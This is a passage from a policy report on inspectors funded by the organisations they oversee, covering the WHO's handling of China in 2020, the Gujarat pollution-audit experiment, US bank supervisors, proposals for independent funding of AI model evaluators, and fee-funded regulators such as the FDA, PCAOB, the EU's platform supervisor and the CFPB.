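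Whether the United States has left the WHO is disputed. The WHO's constitution has no provision for leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave after giving a year's notice and paying its dues in full for the current financial year. The State Department denies that payment is a condition, and the WHO's members disagree. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* reports that in May 2026 a committee of the members' assembly agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million remained unpaid. Iran paid enough to keep its vote. The threat is unlikely to sway a government that says it has no plans to return. The debt might not prevent a later government from returning, since Soviet-bloc countries that walked out in 1949 and 1950 came back a few years later after paying only a fraction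 of what they owed.

With the United States gone, China owes more dues than any other member. In May 2025 it also promised the WHO $500 million over five years, although it was unclear whether the sum included its higher dues. At a rate of about 20 per cent, China would owe roughly $139 million a year anyway, so the pledge means little if it includes them. Seventeen months later, no record of a specific payment had turned up, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on other press coverage. *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (The Star, 2026) also describes China's voluntary giving in 2025 as low. China had earlier objected to the second rise in dues, complaining that it could not tell how much it would owe.

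### Did China's money soften the WHO in early 2020?

The accusation begins with what the WHO said in January 2020. On 14 January it repeated a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the new virus spread between people, although one of its own experts said the same day that limited spread was possible. China confirmed human-to-human transmission on 20 January. On 22 January the WHO's emergency committee split over whether to advise declaring an international emergency, and Tedros waited until 30 January to declare one, after visiting Xi Jinping in Beijing and praising China's response. American officials add that Taiwan had warned the WHO at the end of December. In its message, Taiwan asked about cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan and noted that patients had been isolated, but it did not say outright that the disease was spreading between people.

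An independent panel led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency on 22 January 2020. So there is a fair case that the WHO was too slow and too polite, but a much weaker case that money was the reason.

In 2018 and 2019 China paid the WHO about $86 million, almost all of it dues. The United States paid about $893 million, the Gates Foundation $531 million, Britain $435 million and Germany $292 million. If the WHO had favored its biggest donors, it would have favored the United States, which gave ten times as much as China. China promised another $50 million in March and April 2020, weeks after the disputed decisions. Trump has also complained for years that China pays the WHO too little for its size, which may be true but is hard to reconcile with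 the claim that China bought influence over the agency.

The accusation could still hold if WHO officials were looking ahead, since a rising power may count for more than its current payments suggest. The Bank's managers were thinking about China's future capital, but they were in a live negotiation over a specific sum, and no similar negotiation has emerged at the WHO for January 2020. China did have political influence at the WHO that did not depend on money, including its own vote and those of friendly governments in the assembly that elects the director-general.

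A more direct explanation is that the WHO needed China's cooperation and could not compel it. The International Health Regulations, the treaty on disease outbreaks, oblige governments to report dangerous events and answer the WHO's questions. But they give WHO experts no right to enter a country and set no penalty for failing to report or answer. In June 2020 the Associated Press published details from recordings of internal WHO meetings that January. In the meetings, officials complained that China was holding back data, even as the agency praised it in public in the hope of getting more. The recordings are the best evidence of what WHO officials were thinking, and they support this explanation.

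The WHO's weak powers do not fully excuse Tedros's choice not to criticise China in 2020. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, when the regulations were weaker still, the director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, openly criticised China for concealing cases. Tedros may have judged that flattery would get more data than criticism would, but it doesn't seem to have worked very well.

### The inquiry into the virus's origins

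The same lack of access shaped the inquiry that followed. The WHO negotiated its terms with China in 2020, and a joint team of 17 foreign and 17 Chinese experts worked in Wuhan in early 2021. Their March report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The team's leader, Peter Ben Embarek, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had at first wanted no mention of a laboratory. He said they accepted one on condition that the report recommended no specific studies of that possibility.

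If Ben Embarek's account is right, the foreign experts bargained over the content of a finding, which is serious. But the Chinese side had influence because its experts were co-authors and its government controlled the data and the visas. Ben Embarek did not mention money. On the day the report came out, Tedros said that the team had not examined the laboratory hypothesis thoroughly enough and had struggled to get raw data. In July he called for audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China refused. A new WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that most of the evidence favoured a natural spillover from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had still not shared the early genetic sequences and laboratory records the group had requested.

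The United States resumed its support for the WHO in January 2021, and two months later Tedros was publicly taking the laboratory hypothesis more seriously, as Washington wanted. Nobody has shown that American money caused this change, and the evidence that Chinese money caused the WHO's earlier leniency is no stronger. For *Doing Business*, a draft ranks China 85th, the published report ranks it 78th, and an internal review identifies the three entries staff changed in between. No comparable document shows the WHO altering a finding for a funder, so the charge against it rests on inference.

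The panel led by Clark and Johnson Sirleaf treated money and access as separate problems. It recommended raising dues to two thirds of the base budget and giving WHO experts access to outbreak sites at short notice. In 2022 the member states agreed to raise dues to half of the base budget. They have not agreed to short-notice access, and under the amended health regulations that took effect in September 2025, WHO experts still need the host government's consent to visit.

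## Inspectors hired by the firms they inspect, from factory auditors to AI evaluators

During the pandemic, the WHO depended on China for access but hardly for money. A private auditor usually depends on the firm it audits for both, and the firm can hire a different auditor the next year. Firms buy audits on these terms in accounting, food safety, environmental certification and now AI. The best test of a different arrangement took place in factories in western India.

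### How the Gujarat experiment worked

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to file a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, samples the waste water and chimney gas, and reports to both the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The old rules included safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of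 a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire a private audit firm. They picked 233 at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

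- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

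### Fewer false reports and somewhat less pollution

Late in the second year the colleges also took measurements at some of the plants under the old rules, which made it possible to compare the two groups. The study's regression estimates imply roughly these shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
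| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false passes. Under the old rules, 73 per cent of auditors' readings for particulates, a common air pollutant, fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19 per cent of the repeat measurements did. Auditors were apparently choosing numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

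Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported fewer passes at the plants where the new rules applied. The reform is therefore unlikely to have worked simply by attracting more honest auditors.

The effect on pollution is less certain. In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than the comparison group by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

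Most of the improvement seems to have come from the worst polluters, probably because a truthful report gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent.

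### Which part of the reform worked?

The Gujarat experiment can't isolate the effect of paying auditors from a central pool, because every plant under the new rules also got an assigned auditor and repeat checks. The sample was too small to test each part separately. The pool might have achieved little without the checks, so it is wrong to cite Gujarat as proof that a central pool makes auditors honest.

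Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, higher fees and checks on auditors' work depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements. This reasoning about incentives is convincing, but it is not a result of the experiment.

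The accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because it started a year later, at the beginning of 2010. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules rose sharply at that point, by about 0.26 standard deviations. But all these auditors became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so some other change that year may have contributed.

The researchers estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They warn that the effects might fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

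### Do fees make bank supervisors lenient?

American banking offers a test of inspectors whom firms pay but can't choose for each inspection. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Both use the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (severe trouble). The law fixes the rotation in advance, so neither supervisor systematically examines a bank in its worse years.

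Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how the two kinds of supervisor rated the same bank under identical rules. In the 2013 version of the study, which covers 1996 to 2010, federal supervisors made 62 per cent of all downgrades and state supervisors 38 per cent, while state supervisors made slightly more of the upgrades. States whose supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones also had higher rates of bank failure. This does not prove that leniency caused the failures, but it suggests that the federal supervisors' strictness had some basis.

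Fees are an obvious possible explanation for the gap between state and federal ratings. State supervisors fund their examinations with fees from the banks, while the two federal agencies in the rotation charge these banks nothing for examinations. The researchers did not know what each bank paid, so they used its size as a proxy, because fees rise with a bank's assets. The gap was about 30 per cent wider for banks one standard deviation larger than average. This is consistent with state supervisors being more lenient towards the banks that pay them most, but other differences could also explain it, since large banks employ more local people, can switch more easily to another supervisor, and are harder to understand.

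The evidence is better for two other causes, concern for the local economy and a lack of examiner training. The gap was around 50 per cent wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, which suggests that state supervisors were protecting the local economy. It was narrower in states that spent more of their budget on training examiners. The study found no support for corruption as a cause, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. An earlier abstract by Agarwal and colleagues had listed industry capture among the explanations, so their conclusion changed.

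Kisin and Manela address fees more directly in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*. They argue that a supervisor with a tight budget has a reason to be lenient with banks that pay higher fees, and they find support for this among American banks. The rotation study doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't show how much of the gap fees explain. In American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, Haraf complained that the rotation study was biased because two of its four authors worked in the Federal Reserve System, whose examiners it found to be tougher. The ratings are confidential, so the results are hard for outsiders to check.

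### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

Companies that build the most capable AI models largely decide which outsiders test the models, what the testers may see, who pays and what the public learns. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that a developer either invites an evaluator in or commissions and pays for an evaluation, and that some evaluators have had little information about the model and very little time to test it. The four authors all belong to organisations involved in AI evaluation, so they might benefit from a bigger market for it, but the conflict of interest they describe is the same one that plants and auditors had in Gujarat.

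Duflo and colleagues compare this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities that were built on risky mortgages and later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Strobl and Xia that isolates the role of payment better than the crisis does. It compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

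In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies and give them access similar to an employee's before a model's release. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. An embedded evaluator can learn far more than one who gets a few days with a finished model. But the developer still chooses the evaluator, and Kalkar and colleagues report tensions over what evaluators may publish. Working so closely with a developer could also bias the evaluator. Bazerman and other researchers have argued that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

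On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it can't stop a company from replacing an auditor whose conclusions it dislikes.

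State laws have more force but leave large gaps:

| State | Who must act | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, July 2026 | Large developers of frontier models | A yearly outside audit of catastrophic risks from 2028, by auditors who are competent and "financially independent" of the developers |
| California, September 2026 | Organisations that want official status as evaluators | Proof of expertise, independence and documented methods to gain that status; no developer has to use them |
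| California, September 2026 | AI auditors | Registration with the state by 2029 |

Much in Illinois will depend on what "financially independent" means. A strict reading might rule out any auditor that takes a developer's money, while a loose one might only bar auditors from owning the developer's shares. If developers may choose and pay their auditors, the Illinois system will resemble the old one in Gujarat, where audits were also compulsory. California's official status for evaluators won't solve this problem by itself, because Gujarat certified its auditors too and they still passed plants that were over the limit.

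### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay for evaluations through a fund they don't control. They want it to cover companies that use AI as well as those that build it, although the developers of frontier models would pay first. The plan has five main steps, and the Gujarat experiment tested something similar to most of them:

| Step | Proposed AI fund | Gujarat |
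|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise the money | A law makes companies pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale | The pool held money raised for the study, not fees from plants |
| 2. Manage it | A separate administrator, with no companies or evaluators in its governance | The researchers ran the scheme |
| 3. Assign evaluators | A committee selects from competing bids | Random assignment, in proportion to auditors' capacity |
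| 4. Pay them | Payment at agreed milestones, whatever the findings | A flat fee, then a bonus for accuracy |
| 5. Repeat some tests | A protected reserve pays when set conditions arise | Colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of readings |

Gujarat shows why the level of a compulsory fee matters, because competition there had pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it honestly. It provides no evidence on whether compulsory fees would work. The proposed AI fee would depend on the expected work, such as how complex the assessment is and how much a model has changed. The idea comes partly from the fee that funds the American audit regulator. Evaluators would compete on price only after those without the skills or security for the job had been ruled out, which should discourage them from cutting corners to win work.

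The administrator would be part of the body that licenses evaluators but would be governed separately. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and outside auditors would check its accounts every year. The researchers in Gujarat were in an easier position because they had no reason to please the plants and ran the scheme for only two years. A permanent administrator would have to deal with the same companies year after year.

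To win an assignment, an evaluator would submit a plan setting out its questions, its methods and the evidence it needs. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would choose the evaluator. The developer could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it could not pick a replacement. Random assignment is harder to manipulate than a committee's judgement, but it makes less sense in AI because an evaluator who can test whether a model helps hackers may know nothing about biological weapons. The committee could reduce its own discretion by first deciding who is qualified and then drawing lots among them. One option the paper suggests, a transparent rotation, is close to this.

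Evaluators might also need longer assignments than the Gujarat auditors had. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping an auditor for more than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it probably would at a large AI company.

The evaluator would be paid when it finished collecting data, delivered evidence that others could inspect, and submitted its final assessment. It could not earn more for a favourable finding or for discovering more failures. This is close to the flat fee of the first year in Gujarat, but the plan has no equivalent of the accuracy bonus, which relied on a second laboratory measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet. Many questions about AI have no validated test yet, so when two evaluators disagree, it may be impossible to tell which one is wrong. The licensing body would instead review some of each evaluator's work and consider its quality when making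 later assignments. This is a weaker incentive than the bonus, but probably the best available for now.

The protected reserve would pay for repeating evaluations, retesting after fixes and responding to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The main difference from Gujarat is that evidence of a problem would trigger this work, whereas the colleges there chose readings at random. A careless or dishonest evaluation that looks fine on paper might therefore never be repeated. The licensing body would review a random selection of evaluations but would not normally repeat them.

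Random repeat tests would also need to be much more frequent in a small market. If each job has an independent 20 per cent chance of being repeated, an audit team with 15 plants has a 3.5 per cent chance of getting through the year unchecked (0.8^15). An AI evaluator with three assignments has a 51 per cent chance (0.8^3). To lower that to 3.5 per cent, the fund would have to repeat about two thirds of the evaluations. This would be expensive, although the administrator could save money by repeating only the most important tests in each evaluation.

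### What could go wrong with the fund

The shortage of evaluators may be the most immediate problem. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the experiment than it could use, and 42 audit firms were active across its two groups in the first year. The pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from Bogen and two co-authors that evaluators and the people who work for developers also share social circles and similar ideas about which AI risks matter. Even if an administrator stops a developer from choosing its evaluator, the evaluator may still hope to work for that developer one day. The fund would offer grants for training and for new entrants, but these would take time to have an effect, and the Illinois audits start in 2028.

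Developers would also still control access. An outsider can sample a factory's pollution at the pipe or chimney. In Gujarat, plants knew the dates of ordinary audits and could run more cleanly on those days, but they did not know when the colleges would come. An AI evaluator needs the developer's models, records and staff, so a surprise visit is of little use without the developer's help. In October Anthropic promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which Kalkar and colleagues call vague.

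They propose an independent arbiter whose decisions on access would bind both sides. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. This would work only if missing evidence had consequences. Under their proposal, evaluators would supply findings and leave penalties to regulators and courts. In Gujarat, the regulator could cut off polluters' electricity, but an AI developer with an inconclusive report might face only bad publicity.

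The companies that pay could also influence the administrator. The plan keeps them out of its governance but lets them give technical advice on requests for proposals, where they can steer the questions away from awkward answers. Evaluators also have an interest in the outcome, since more compulsory testing means more work for them. The plan would shield the licensing body from political shifts and cuts in government funding, but someone accountable to the public must still approve the fund's fees, and companies can lobby that person too.

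The paper's example of a weaker arrangement is Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. In the board's early years, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for six years of work. Meta can't take that money back, but the board relies on Meta for more when the trust runs low. Compulsory fees would stop AI developers from letting the money run out. Developers who wanted to pay less would have to persuade lawmakers to cut the fee, which is harder but still possible for some of the richest companies in the world.

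## Regulators financed by fees on the industry they supervise

Several regulators already rely on compulsory fees like those that Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI evaluators. They differ in who pays and in who decides how much the regulator may collect and spend.

| Regulator | Who pays | Recent yearly income from this source | Who sets the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for drug reviews | Drug companies | Roughly $1.5 billion | Congress, every five years, after talks between the FDA and the industry |
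| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Listed companies and securities brokers | $306 million | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), every year |
| European Commission, for supervising very large online platforms | The platforms' owners | €54.8 million | The Commission, every year, with a legal cap for each firm |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | The Federal Reserve | At most about $445 million | The bureau's director, up to a limit set by Congress |

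Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) a source of money that looked even safer than a fee, instead of having it charge the lenders it supervises.

### Drug companies pay for drug reviews

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has judged it safe and effective. In the 1980s companies and patients complained that the FDA's reviews took too long. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay towards the reviews, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines. Congress has renewed the arrangement six times, according to BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026).

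In the 2025 fiscal year the FDA charged drug companies $4.3 million for an application with clinical data and just over $400,000 a year for an approved product, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. Fees of all kinds supply about half of the FDA's budget and roughly two thirds of the budget for its human drugs programme. Congress can't simply replace tax money with fees, because the FDA may collect them only if its appropriations stay above their 1997 level, adjusted for inflation.

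A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. Approval also creates a new annual fee, but this gives the agency little financial reason to approve a drug. The FDA sets its rates to meet a target for total revenue, so an extra approved drug mostly makes everyone else's fee a little smaller.

The industry has more influence over the terms of the reviews. Companies negotiate both the fees and the "performance goals" with the FDA (Holland & Knight, 2026). The main goal is to act on 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months and 90 per cent of urgent ones within six. Minutes published by the FDA show the two sides reviewing a draft agreement together and revising each other's wording. Consumer groups attend separate meetings. In April 2026 they raised concerns about public health, transparency and researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026). A month later,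 in a half-hour online meeting, the agency confirmed to patient and consumer groups that its talks with the industry were over.

It is odd for drug companies to help write the performance targets of the FDA, which judges their products, while patients hear about the result afterwards, even though there are good reasons to consult the companies. They know where reviews get stuck, and patients also gain when a useful drug arrives sooner. Congress has the final say on the targets, which set a date for a decision that the FDA can meet by rejecting the drug.

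### Do deadlines make reviews worse?

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA's review deadlines had caused approvals to bunch in the weeks just before them. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 28.

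One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so late approvals might go wrong more often even if nobody hurried. This may explain part of the gap, but it is less convincing as a full explanation because the comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer to review.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that some of the study's data were wrong and that the agency's own records showed no significant pattern. The authors corrected their data but stood by their conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems after last-minute approvals. The link is plausible, but the two sides never agreed on its size.

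Faster reviews may be worth it even if the deadlines do harm. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee programme had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. On its most pessimistic assumptions, drugs approved under the programme that later left the market had caused the loss of about 56,000 years. These estimates are rough, but they make it hard to call the programme as a whole a failure.

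Carpenter's evidence is about the deadlines attached to the fees. An FDA funded entirely by taxes would face the same pressure if Congress gave it the same deadlines, so none of this shows that the FDA favours companies because they pay.

### The current renewal talks

The FDA's authority to charge these fees expires at the end of September 2027. The agency published a proposed agreement for the following five years on 14 August 2026 and invited comments until 16 October, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The draft keeps the existing review timelines but would let the FDA extend a deadline once, at its discretion. If reviewers can use the extension when they are not ready to decide, it might reduce the last-minute rush that Carpenter and colleagues describe.

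Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that the talks also covered "America First" fee incentives. Marty Makary, who led the FDA when the talks opened in July 2025, had suggested lower fees. So governments also see uses for the fee schedule that have little to do with the cost of reviewing drugs.

If the programme expired, the FDA would lose a large part of its income and companies would wait longer for decisions. That shared interest probably helps explain why Congress has always renewed it. But the need for renewal every five years also gives anyone who wants a concession from the FDA a good opportunity to seek one.

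### The audit regulator and its clients' clients

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The audit firms pay only small registration charges. Under section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, most of the PCAOB's funding comes from the companies they audit. This separates those who pay the regulator from those it supervises much more clearly than the FDA's fees do.

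The PCAOB divides the companies' part of the fee roughly in proportion to their market value and exempts the smallest. For 2026 that part is $280.3 million, so a company with 1 per cent of the total market value would owe about $2.8 million. Companies can't easily avoid paying, because an auditor may not sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that is behind with its fee, and a listed company can't do without that opinion for long.

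The separation is not perfect. Listed companies choose and pay their auditors, and some would rather have a cheap audit than a strict one. Audit firms can also gain influence in ways that no funding formula prevents. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after some of its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through people KPMG had hired from the regulator.

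The recent pressure on the PCAOB has come from the federal government. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and must approve its budget. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in the bill. In July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins.

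The PCAOB then proposed a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent below the previous year's, and the SEC approved it on 22 January. The fee fell by 18.4 per cent. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the PCAOB expected to end 2026 with 817 staff, 47 fewer than a year earlier. The chair's salary fell by 52 per cent and the other board members' salaries by 42 per cent.

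Budget cuts explain only part of the PCAOB's lower fee, although the acting chair, George Botic, attributed it to "these reductions" (Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*). The fee fell by about $69 million and the budget by only $37.6 million, so the PCAOB must be covering the other $31 million or so from elsewhere, probably from savings. It will eventually have to raise the fee or spend less.

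According to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), Atkins called control of the budget "a crucial check" on the PCAOB's power over audit firms and said the fee works as a tax on public companies. He has a point, since companies can't refuse to pay and have no vote on the amount. But his *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026) also describes the cut as an "initial step" in refocusing the regulator. An official who can dismiss the board and shrink its budget can change what it does without being one of the payers. Nothing suggests that the SEC made this cut to protect a particular audit firm, and losing 47 of 864 posts should leave most inspections intact.

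### Europe's fee on very large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to deal with illegal content and to be more open about how they work. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these services itself and charges their owners for the cost.

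The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out how the fee is calculated. The Commission estimates its costs for the following year and divides them among the services according to each service's number of users and how many days of the year the rules covered it. No company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its corporate group's worldwide annual net income. For a group with net income of €10 billion, the cap is €5 million. Like the ceiling on UN dues, the cap shifts any amount above it to the other payers.

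Suppose that supervision costs €20 million and three companies each own one service:

| | Monthly EU users | Net income | Share before the cap | Cap | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 250 million | €10 billion | €10 million | €5 million | €5 million |
| Company B | 150 million | €40 billion | €6 million | €20 million | €9 million |
| Company C | 100 million | €30 billion | €4 million | €15 million | €6 million |

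A's cap leaves €5 million unpaid. B and C divide it three to two, in line with their users.

A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Preliminary figures for the first year showed that X and Amazon would pay nothing, while Google's owner, Alphabet, and Meta would pay about €31 million of the €45.2 million total, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023). Amazon had revenue of $514 billion in 2022. Both companies were adding to the supervisor's workload, since X was arguing publicly with regulators and Amazon was suing over its designation as a very large platform. When Meta challenged its own bill, it objected that such companies pay nothing (Cyprus Mail's *Meta challenges supervisory fee for EU online content rules* (2024)).

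Meta's complaint seems fair. A cap based on profit protects struggling firms, but it also means that when a huge company has one bad year, its competitors must cover its share. Even a cap of 0.005 per cent of revenue would have allowed a charge of about $26 million for Amazon. The same gap may soon matter for AI. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), but its owner, OpenAI, will owe nothing for any year that follows a loss.

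Companies must pay their fees by 31 December for the year ahead, and late payers owe interest. In 2025 the European Commission charged €54.8 million, and every company paid on time, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). By contrast, fewer than a third of UN members pay their dues on time.

The Commission has had more trouble spending the money. It expected supervision to cost €58.2 million in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will deduct the €15.7 million surplus from a later bill. For 2027 it plans to spend €58.5 million and charge only €42.9 million, according to the European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026). This arrangement is more favourable to the regulator than the UN's old rule was, because the Commission gives back only money it has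 received. It plans to have 270 staff on this work in 2027, up from the equivalent of about 138 in 2025.

### Meta and TikTok challenge their bills

Meta and TikTok sued over the fees for 2023. To count users, the Commission had relied on two data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, because the platforms counted differently and some kept their figures confidential. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the platforms' own numbers.

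On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the bills for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on the narrower ground that the Commission had attached its counting method to each company's bill (*TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025). The court accepted that the Commission could use one method for everyone. But because the method was an essential part of the fee, the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a type of general rule that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

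The court kept the annulled bills in force until the Commission corrected them, for no more than 12 months after the judgments became final, so the companies did not get their money back. It found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and it worried that refunding Meta, TikTok and others could leave the Commission unable to supervise anyone.

The Commission appealed in November 2025, so the 12 months can't begin until the appeals end. By February 2026 it had made writing a new counting method a lower priority, according to *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026). By the end of March, eleven cases were under way over the bills for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had joined the challengers. Their arguments concern the use of a whole group's profits as well as the user counts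 (MLex, *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee*, 2026). The General Court did not settle the dispute over group profits in the TikTok case, so the companies could still win more than a procedural change.

These lawsuits are a much safer way for a payer to object than withholding payment. Meta and TikTok kept paying while they sued, and a court decided whether their objections had merit. The Commission still scrutinized both companies, and in October 2025 it announced preliminary findings that they had broken the Digital Services Act.

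A secure income from fees doesn't protect a regulator from other forms of government pressure, such as sanctions, which the International Criminal Court has also faced. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. The US State Department later announced sanctions on five people, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on X's side, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*.

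### The consumer bureau whose director would not ask for money

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces federal rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. Congress deliberately kept the bureau out of the annual budget process when it created the agency in 2010 (Goodwin, *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory*, 2026). The director asks the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for whatever is "reasonably necessary", up to a limit, and the Federal Reserve must transfer it. The Federal Reserve earns most of its income from interest on bonds, so neither lenders nor a budget committee can threaten to withhold the money.

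Lenders instead challenged the arrangement in court, arguing that it broke the constitutional rule that the government may spend money only under an appropriation made by law. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation needs only a law that authorises spending from a specified source for designated purposes, which the 2010 law did.

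The victory soon mattered less than who ran the bureau. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became its acting head. He told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it still had about $710 million, a reserve that could have kept it going through a crisis. The administration also planned to dismiss most of the staff, but Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued an injunction in March.

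Congress cut the limit on transfers to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from 12 to 6.5 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The new limit is $445 million, compared with $785.4 million in 2024, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026). Congress made the cut through an ordinary law, even though the bureau's funding is outside the annual budget process.

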